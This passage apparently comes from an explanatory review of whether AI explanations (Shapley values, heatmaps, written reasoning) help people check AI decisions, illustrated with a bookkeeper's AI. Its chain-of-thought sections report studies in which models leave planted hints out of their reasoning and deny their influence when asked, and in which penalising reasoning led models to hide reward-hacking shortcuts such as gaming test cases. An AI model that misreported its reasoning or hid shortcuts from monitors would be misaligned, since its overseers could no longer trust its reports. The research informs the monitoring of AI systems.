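Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger test with Shapley values. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 judgements about cases such as loan applications and financial transactions. Each participant saw some cases with explanations and some without. None of the eight Shapley variants reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The variant that fills in missing features from matching cases raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%.

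This combination is worrying, although the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For that same variant, a rough 95% confidence interval allows for accuracy falling from 80% to 73% or rising to 85%. The experiment rules out a very large benefit but could have missed one of a few percentage points. The standard technical measures also did not predict which explanations participants would find clear. Setting missing features to zero had done best when features were removed, but participants were especially likely to call the resulting explanations confusing.

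*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit. In one of these 23, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and most of the improvement came from the AI's predictions rather than its heatmaps. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the predictions, and 88.5% when heatmaps were added. The 0.8-point gain from the heatmaps could be due to chance, and 31% of the changes that the neurosurgeons made after seeing them were wrong.

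Most of the 51 studies were also small, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on patients' chest x-rays during normal work, and it did not change their diagnoses.

A few studies find benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, though 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment with dermatologists and found that AI advice with explanations was no better than AI advice alone.

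In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief awakenings in recordings of sleep. When they used an AI to check their finished work, they performed about 30% better with explanations than without them. But the display combined attributions with confidence scores, so we can't tell how much the attributions contributed.

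### The right place and the right judgement

An attribution can show that the AI relied on the wrong part of the input. If a heatmap highlights a hospital's logo in the corner of an x-ray, the radiologist has good reason to ignore the prediction. A heatmap centred on the lung is less informative, because the AI may have mistaken a harmless blood vessel for a lesion. A surgeon in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) complained of a related problem: "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident".

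This limits how many errors an attribution can expose. Suppose the bookkeeper's AI flags 100 honest invoices. In 30 cases it read a smudge as part of the amount. In the other 70 it read everything correctly but gave too much weight to the supplier being new. A faithful attribution would point her to the smudges in the first 30 and correctly identify the new supplier as the reason for the other 70 flags. Unless she has another way to judge those 70 invoices, her recovery rate on these errors can't exceed 30%.

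Heatmaps probably suited the factory task so well because finding the right place was most of the task. The heatmap marked a spot on the circuit board, and the worker could compare it with the reference picture to see whether a component was missing. A geneticist who sees that the AI focused on a child's eyes still has to decide whether their shape indicates a syndrome, which is the difficult part. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their participants, AI systems and error rates.

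The two features of the flagged invoice differ in the same way. The bookkeeper can compare the amount with the order in a few seconds, and may find that the AI misread the amount or that the supplier delivered only part of the goods. She can confirm just as quickly that the supplier is new, but she would have to call the supplier to find out whether it is honest.

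## Written reasoning as an explanation

If the bookkeeper's AI is a language model, it can write out reasons for a flag. She can treat this text as an intermediate output, meaning the working behind the answer, and check each step against the invoice. She can also treat it as a reasoning attribution, meaning an account of why the model gave its answer, but she can't tell whether that account is true just by reading it. Every step can be correct even if the model reached its answer some other way.

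### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. If it has to answer a hard question at once, it can't write out intermediate steps and use them to reach the answer. In 2022, Jason Wei and others at Google showed that large models solve more arithmetic and logic problems if they first write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Takeshi Kojima and others got a similar effect just by adding "let's think step by step" to the question.

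Suppose the bookkeeper asks for the cost of three chairs at 80 euros each, with a 10% discount and 20% tax. The model writes 240, then 216, then 259.20. It can use each figure it has written to compute the next, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation at once.

Developers now train reasoning models to write such text without being asked. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of reasoning that came before right answers, whether or not that reasoning describes how the model reached them.

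In the format set out in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), special markers separate the reasoning from the answer that follows. With *C* for the question and everything else in the prompt, *R* for the reasoning and *A* for the answer, the model draws:

*R* from P(*R* | *C*), then *A* from P(*A* | *C*, *R*)

The prompt *C* appears in both expressions, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without leaving any sign in the reasoning. This differs from a concept bottleneck model, where the input can affect the answer only through the concepts on the screen.

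Some of a model's work may also never be written out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

### Raw text, summaries and later justifications

What a user sees under a heading such as "reasoning" may not be the text that the model wrote before answering. Imagine that the bookkeeper's AI flags an invoice with a new bank account. She might see any of these:

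| Text | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | "The account is new. Did the supplier announce a change? I can't find a letter, but I only have this year's emails. Assume it didn't." |
| Summary | "Found an unannounced change of bank account." |
| Later justification | "I flagged this invoice because the supplier never announced its new account." |

Only the raw reasoning existed before the answer, so only it can have influenced the answer. The summary is a shortened, reworded version that the developer controls, and in this example it omits the one sentence that would have sent the bookkeeper to last year's emails. The model writes the justification when she asks why, after the flag has appeared on her screen.

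*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists how much of their models' reasoning the main developers showed in March 2026. In the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, users saw summaries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. The split remained in September, when Conklin and North (*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) checked the documentation. They found that OpenAI still offered summaries and kept the reasoning itself unreadable, while programmers could read the full reasoning of Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3.

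According to Chen and colleagues, summaries spare users from reading large amounts of text and limit leaks of sensitive material. Developers probably have a commercial reason to use them too. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of reasoning text as training material for other models. Raw text from DeepSeek's R1 model improved those models' accuracy more than summaries or later explanations of the same text did, so a developer that publishes raw reasoning also helps its competitors.

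People in the same experiment rated the raw text the hardest to understand, the most frustrating to read and the least faithful. They found summaries and explanations written afterwards more faithful, although neither can have influenced the original answer, so readers apparently judge faithfulness by how clear a text is.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. Suppose the model assigns a 900-euro laptop to "equipment". The experimenter asks again and adds, "My colleague thinks it belongs under office supplies." The model now answers "office supplies" and argues briefly that laptops wear out quickly. If the colleague's opinion isn't in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

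Repeating this over many questions gives a mention rate:

mention rate = answers that the hint changed and whose reasoning mentions it / all answers that the hint changed

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have changed without the hint. If 60 of 100 answers move to the hinted option, and 5 would have moved there on a rerun without the hint, the hint accounts for about 55. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 55, the mention rate is about 27%.

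In an early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and others arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models with several kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though both models are long out of date.

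*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites other work from 2025 that found different kinds of omission. One group found that models corrected their own mistakes with no mention of the correction, and another found harmless-looking reasoning alongside harmful behaviour.

Even when the mention rate is low, the rest of the text may still help the model reach its answer. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, because doing so takes no working out. In a five-step calculation, however, it may well need the earlier figures on the page to get the later ones right. A high mention rate is also limited as evidence, because it covers only the influences that the experimenters thought to plant.

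### Changing the reasoning itself

A hint in the question can influence a model's answer other than through its reasoning. To test whether the reasoning affects the answer at all, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* inserted hints into the reasoning instead, as short made-up passages. The models continued as if they had written the passages themselves.

Across 45,000 samples from three leading reasoning models, hints inserted into the written reasoning reliably changed the answers. The reasoning therefore influences the answer and does not just describe a decision the model has already made. But when the experimenters asked the models directly about the hints' influence, the models systematically concealed it.

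The result doesn't require a motive, though "concealed" suggests one. A model asked why it gave an answer writes a new text, and a plausible reason is easy to write. Either way, if the bookkeeper asks the AI whether a colleague's remark affected its answer and it replies no, she has learned very little.

As the title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* suggests, a model may also settle on an answer early and spend the rest of its reasoning supporting it. The insertion experiment doesn't rule this out. It shows that changing the written reasoning can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how often the model's own, unaltered reasoning does so.

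### Training that hides shortcuts

Developers read their models' reasoning too, partly to catch reward hacking, which is getting a good score in training through an unintended shortcut. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. If the reasoning discusses the shortcut, developers may be tempted to penalise the model for it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

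*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, talk of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

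If the number of shortcuts had also risen by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459, and the number mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought shortcuts had fallen by a tenth, when they had risen by a quarter. A developer who searched for the telltale words would have seen an even larger apparent drop.

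Avoiding penalties on an AI's reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a task that a model could complete only by tampering with the checking program or reading the answer out of it. The experimenters penalised the model for mentioning this in its final output, but never for what it wrote in its reasoning. According to the title, such a penalty can make the reasoning less revealing too. A vendor that trains an AI to give tactful answers could unintentionally have the same effect, and the bookkeeper couldn't tell from the text.

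### Which formats help people find errors

Even perfectly faithful reasoning is useful only if people can spot its errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in six formats. The experimenters kept only the problems it got right in all six, then inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some of the solutions. Participants had to say whether there was an error and in which step.

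| Format | Preferred overall | Correct texts wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

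Nearly half of the participants preferred reasoning written as a plan or as a series of smaller problems, but participants overall checked it best in plain text. They also found plain text the easiest to understand and said they would rely on it the most. The mismatch between preference and performance was greatest for the smaller-problems format, which more people chose than any other as the best for evaluating reasoning critically, but which produced the most false alarms.

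Each person judged each format on only one problem, some with a planted error and some without, so 7.7% and 20.8% could be as few as 2 false alarms in 26 texts and 5 in 24. A difference that small may well be chance. The gap between plain text and plans in locating errors is much larger and less likely to be chance. Plain text and smaller problems hardly differed on that measure, so the experiment is evidence against plans and templates more than against structure in general. The formats also weren't tested on quite the same terms, because only the smaller-problem and template formats had planted errors on the factual questions.

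Plans may do badly for the same reason as flowcharts of an agent's actions, which looked sensible even when the numbers were wrong. Headings help readers somewhat. With plans, 60% of answers identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, as did 64% with templates and 45% to 58% with the other formats. But readers agreed little about which step mattered most, least of all when reading templates.

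### The errors people miss

Lim and colleagues planted errors that readers could point to. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also tested omissions. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Some texts were sound, while others skipped a necessary step, contradicted themselves or contained an invented detail.

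| Text | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers missed about 60% of the omissions. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, omissions were also the most common error, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people often leave out obvious steps.

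With rates like these, finding nothing wrong is weak reassurance. Suppose half of the AI's texts skip an important step and the other half are sound. If a reader has no complaint, the chance that a step is missing is still:

0.5 × 0.606 / (0.5 × 0.606 + 0.5 × 0.845) = 42%

She started at 50%, so her careful reading has barely moved the odds.

The bookkeeper's agent made this kind of omission with the missing 312 euros, because it never ruled out a double payment. The bookkeeper can notice this only if she thinks of double payments herself.

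The more readers agreed with the AI's verdict, the more they trusted it (a correlation of 0.82). Readers who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as readers of sound texts did, with an average of 3.12, while those who reported the error averaged 1.99. Noticing an error may lower trust, but people who dislike the verdict may also look harder for an error or simply claim there is one. If people look for errors because they disagree, the bookkeeper will read the reasoning least critically when she and the AI have made the same mistake.

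Tone also affected how often readers reported errors. They reported them in 50.4% of texts with cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of texts with confident wording such as "clearly". Their trust hardly differed. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize texts less. However, the averages are too low to cover only the flawed texts, so they seem to include texts without errors. Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms.

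This was also a hard test. Moral verdicts often have no answer that a reader could look up, and participants gave a single yes or no on whether a text they might only have skimmed contained errors. A bookkeeper with the invoice in front of her should be better at spotting contradictions and invented details. Omissions are harder for her to spot too, unless she compares the text with the invoice line by line.

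### Long texts and self-assessment

The texts in these experiments were short. Lim and colleagues used problems that averaged about four steps, which are much easier to follow than the raw output of a reasoning model, which can run to over a hundred steps. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to diagnose an example of such output that contained errors. The users complained that such texts were long and repetitive, and that they couldn't connect conclusions to premises when the model kept revising its earlier statements.

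*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. It found that shorter reasoning tended to be more accurate, so length is not a sign of quality. This holds only when comparing reasoning on the same question, since harder questions need more working. Reasoning that spent less of its length reviewing earlier steps also tended to be more accurate on the same question. A model that is struggling with a question probably writes more, as a person might.

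A long text can still make a good impression. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues studied how reasoning traces affect people's performance and their judgement of it. According to Conklin and North, participants' subjective ratings rose but their performance did not. Koch reports that in a separate experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, which used law-school test questions, people using an AI also overrated their own scores.

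Marking up the text doesn't reliably solve this. Conklin and North cite research in which highlighting the facts used in each step helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong answers more persuasive.

### Software that checks each step

Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag to take over part of the reading. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the reasoning into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and records which earlier sentences each one depends on.
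2. The software searches the web for evidence about factual claims. If the sources conflict or it finds none, it flags the sentence.
3. A language model translates each inference into logical formulas, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion follows from its premises. An unstated assumption is enough to fail this check.

The user sees a diagram of the steps, with suspected errors in red and lines from each one to the later steps that rely on it. Clicking on a suspected error shows the evidence or the premises.

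The third stage tests whether the stated premises are enough, so it doesn't have to think of what might be missing, which a human reader would have to do. However, it also flags harmless gaps. Chen and colleagues tested the software on 13 texts containing 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. On average, it flagged 80% of the real errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. When simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right.

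In a text with 100 checkable sentences, 20 of them wrong, ReasonDiag would find 16 errors and raise about 36 false alarms at the average rates, while the simple question would find 13 and raise about 17. Finding three more errors could be worth 19 more false alarms in a legal contract, but not in a lunch receipt. The reader may save some time on the false alarms, because 44% of them followed from an earlier step that the software had misjudged. A reader who clears that step can dismiss many of the others.

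Park and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used language models to look for errors. When asked a general question, the models found 31% of omissions. When the prompt described the kinds of error to look for, the models found 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, the models found 90% but also wrongly flagged half of the error-free texts.

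Sixteen people, many of them students, tried ReasonDiag on two flawed texts and rated it highly, with an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. A mathematics student traced a wrong answer back through a 97-step calculation to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant, examining a baseball question, found a statistic that the model had first given with the words "but I'm not sure" and later repeated as fact without checking anything in between.

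These cases show what the tool can do for willing users. They don't show that it helps people catch more errors than reading would, since no one in the study worked with the plain text for comparison. After finding the red mark, users also have to work out the cause of the error, which one participant said still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

Conklin and North suggest putting the steps in order of priority, so that a reader with little time starts in the right place. The priority of a step *v* would be:

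*S*(*v*) = *U*(*v*) × *D*(*v*)

*U* is how uncertain the step is, and *D* is how much depends on it. In the flag for the new bank account, "Assume the supplier didn't announce the change" might have a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 10, because the whole conclusion depends on it, so its priority is 5. "The account number has 22 digits" might be just as uncertain, but nothing depends on it, so its priority is 0. Conklin and North call the rule a hypothesis and have not tested it. Like any check on written steps, it would also miss steps that were left out, because they have no score.

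### When an unfaithful text is still useful

Suppose the bookkeeper's AI found "259.20" in an email from the supplier and then wrote the three steps to match, without ever working out the price of the three chairs. The steps would be a false account of where the answer came from, but the calculation would still be correct. She can check it herself by multiplying 3 by 80, taking off 10% and adding 20%. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid if every step follows, no matter how its author came up with it.

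The check works even if the email is wrong. If the email had said 269.20, the AI would have had to include a false step to reach that figure, perhaps by writing that 216 plus 20% is 269.20. A reader who does the multiplication will catch the error without knowing about the email.

This defence of unfaithful reasoning is strong, but it holds only if the reader can check each step and the steps together are enough to establish the answer. The reader must also actually check them, which is realistic for three steps but much less so for ninety-seven.

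This check fails if the working leaves something out. If the order also included a 40-euro delivery charge, all three steps would be correct but the total would be too low. To notice the omission, she would have to compare the working with the order itself, and readers in Park and colleagues' experiment tended to miss omissions.

It also fails if the steps don't settle the question, as with most matters of judgement. Suppose two suppliers send quotes for the chairs. The AI recommends the one listed first, giving as its reasons the lower price and two-year guarantee. Both reasons are true, but the other supplier delivers sooner and accepts returns, and the AI would have recommended it for those reasons if its quote had come first. Every statement in either explanation would be true, but neither would mention that the order of the quotes decided the recommendation.

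In cases like this, the bookkeeper needs faithfulness, because she wants to know what the AI responds to and whether it will do the same with the next pair of quotes. Reading the reasoning more closely won't tell her, so she has to swap the two quotes and ask again to see whether the answer changes. Developers checking whether an AI took a shortcut have the same problem, because a program that just prints the expected test results can come with reasoning in which every sentence is true.

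## Which explanations improve joint work, and when

Experiments on heatmaps, editable concepts and written reasoning have conflicting results on whether explanations help. Many of the experiments were small, so chance could explain some of the conflict. Pooling the results shows what usually happens, but an average can hide the conditions under which an explanation works.

### Pairs and their better partner

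*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better working alone.

The result depended heavily on which partner was better at the task. Pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Both patterns appear in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both hotel reviews and birds. On reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On birds, they were right 81% of the time alone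 and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, even when the AI was better at the task.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results. This is only weak evidence against explanations, because the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

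In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering newer AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, human-AI pairs still did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

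This time, experiments with explanations did show larger gains over people working alone. But those gains include the benefit of the AI's answer, so they don't show what the explanation added. The reviewers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and their checks on the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

### What explanations add to the answer

Measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing people who see the AI's answer and an explanation with people who see only the answer. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such experiments, with 7,706 participants, and found that explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is about one more right answer in 110 decisions. Answers with explanations improved performance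 by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI, so most of the benefit came from the answers.

Even 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could have been due to chance. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these figures did not differ significantly.

Five unusual comparisons accounted for most of the disagreement between the studies, so the typical experiment shows a small gain and a few show quite different results. Haag suspects that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. The review can't test this, and it covers only decisions that are either right or wrong.

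### Finding out who was right

Participants in most experiments never learn whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included such feedback in any condition. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

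Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations. Pairs given explanations without feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone, while pairs given both did 0.30 better. Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanations.

This may be because feedback lets people learn which of the AI's reasons are reliable. Suppose the bookkeeper's AI gives "new supplier" as the reason for some flags and "changed bank account" for others. Both sound sensible, but if she finds out each time whether the invoice was fraudulent, she can learn that a changed bank account is a much better sign of fraud than a new supplier.

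The evidence for feedback is thin, though. The positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave it may have had easier tasks or more suitable explanations. Berger and colleagues checked the features recorded in the original review one at a time, and the pattern remained, but other differences could still explain it. Feedback also doesn't always help. Behzad and colleagues gave it after every decision, and their participants still followed wrong predictions about as often.

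### The same kinds of help on two tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of support on two very different tasks. One was a visual puzzle in which people chose the missing panel that completed a pattern in a grid of shapes. The other was a set of logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The participants were university students with a background in science or engineering, who were paid for each right answer.

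In a first study, 27 students attempted up to 16 puzzles in three stages. Working alone, they were right 37.0% of the time. After seeing the AI's answer, they could change their own, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. Then they saw either a written explanation or a heatmap and could change their answer again. Accuracy was 48.8% after this stage, but average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

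A second study gave 100 other students ten puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right six times out of ten. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, while the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities to its answer made no significant difference.

The logic questions gave a different result. Eighty students answered ten questions each, in four groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six. The explanations came either from the AI itself, in this case ChatGPT-5, or from human experts:

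| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group beat the AI's 60%. The formula for joint accuracy confirms the figures for that group and for the students who saw only the answer:

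0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725

0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.485

Each group made 200 decisions, 120 with a right answer from the AI and 80 with a wrong one. Students who saw only the AI's answer accepted 75 of the right answers and corrected 22 of the wrong ones. Those who also saw its explanation accepted 107 and corrected 38. Of the 48 additional correct decisions, 32 came from accepting right answers and 16 from correcting wrong ones. The explanation therefore mainly reduced under-reliance, but it also helped students catch errors, which persuasion alone would not do.

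This is one of the largest benefits of an explanation in any experiment, so its limits matter. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the pairs also did better than students working alone. Each group saw only four wrong answers, and the result may depend on how easy the flaws in those four explanations were to spot. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for differences in corrections and differences in accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The two tasks differed in more than their subject. For example, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions, which would make its probabilities less useful there.

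### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2022) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. How faithfully the explanation describes the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI only says there is a way out, the user has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But a bad path doesn't prove there is no way out. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one proves very little, because the other two might be closer. She would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

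Most explanations in experiments don't work like this. Highlighting the words that made an AI call a hotel review fake shows what the AI responded to, but an honest review could contain the same words. The AI may also give a bad reason for a right answer, which could lead the user to reject the answer. Fok and Weld cite five studies in which explanations helped a person and an AI together do better than either alone, on tasks such as mazes and factual questions. However, they sorted the studies after the results were known, so this supports their account without really testing it.

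### Whether checking is worth the effort

People who can check an answer may not think it worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

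Drawing the AI's path on the maze reduced over-reliance only in the hardest mazes. In easy ones, people could find the exit themselves, so the path saved them almost no effort. Writing the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help even in hard mazes, because people had to trace it step by step. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

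Another experiment supports this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were paid for accuracy relied less on an AI whose advice was usually wrong, and overrode it more often.

Both accounts fit into one rule, much like the one for taking part in an agent's work. Checking pays if:

(1 − *a*) · *d* · *L* > *C*

Fok and Weld focus mainly on *d*, the chance that a check catches and corrects an error, which stays low if the explanation can't expose a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues used displays to change *C* and bonuses to change *L*, the loss from a missed error.

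Suppose a wrong total costs the bookkeeper's firm 10 euros on average, and a check takes one euro's worth of her time and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each check is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.60 euros, so she should check. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a check is worth only 40 cents, and she should stop. But a display that cuts the cost of a check to 30 cents would make checking worthwhile again.

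### How well the two accounts fit

The heatmaps on the puzzles fit Fok and Weld's account because they show which shapes influenced the AI's answer but not whether it found the right pattern. Readers could in principle check the AI's written explanations of the puzzles, but they had to translate sentences about shapes back into pictures. These explanations, like the written directions through the maze, fit the account based on the effort of checking better.

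The logic questions and their explanations were both in words, so a student could check each step of an explanation against the passage on the screen with fairly little effort.

It is harder to explain why students who saw the experts' explanations scored only 55.5%. Those explanations were also in words, so students could check them, but evidently that was not enough. Students rated the AI's explanations as clearer (4.40 compared with 3.70 out of 5), which suggests that they took less effort to check. However, students may also have rated them higher because they had helped.

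Written explanations from an AI can also do harm when people have to read something else to check them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people judged an AI's answers about a document. Those who saw the AI's explanation as well as the document relied on its answers more and were worse at detecting errors than those who had only the document. Those who saw passages from the document relied on the answers less, and sometimes too little. People probably read the AI's explanation instead of the document, whereas on the logic questions the source was a short passage that students had to read anyway.

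Neither account predicted all of these results, and it is easy to conclude afterwards that a helpful explanation must have been checkable. A better test would measure whether an explanation is checkable before looking at how people decide. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind, based on whether a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Experts in a trivia tournament

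People did unusually well with AI in *AI, Take the Wheel*, which followed 23 experienced trivia players through 24 matches. Each team could draft two AIs per game from a pool of 16, built on models that are now dated. The study separates players' decisions about whether to let an AI act, made before they see its answer, from their decisions about whether to adopt an answer they have seen. Most experiments mix the two.

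The first decision was whether to mute an AI that might otherwise buzz in and lose the team points. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But teams chose the best moment only 9% of the time and muted too late 73% of the time. They usually waited until an AI had made mistakes that lost them points.

For the second decision, teams agreed on their own answer before they saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final ones 81.7%. A team that always picked the right AI when at least one was right would have scored 77.6%. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where that could happen.

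Several things favoured the teams. They were experts, they could discuss the answers, and the organisers had written questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses. Teams also learned which AIs to trust as the tournament went on. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. Berger and colleagues would expect feedback to produce this improvement, but every team received feedback, so practice could also explain it.

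Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But teams were also drawn to explanations that contained quotes or repeated the question's wording. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. The bookkeeper may feel reassured when her AI quotes an invoice, even if the quote has little to do with the conclusion.

### Answering before seeing the advice

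Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a popular remedy for over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, lists it among the measures that can make people think harder. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Another example is making people wait for the AI's explanation.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and others found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, it also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants in the 2021 study performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for companies that sell the software.

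Losing right answers can easily cancel out the benefit. Suppose the bookkeeper's AI is right 80% of the time, and answering first raises her recovery rate from 30% to 50%. She then corrects 40 more wrong totals per thousand. But if her agreement rate falls from 90% to 85%, she also replaces 40 more right totals with wrong ones, and accuracy stays at 78%.

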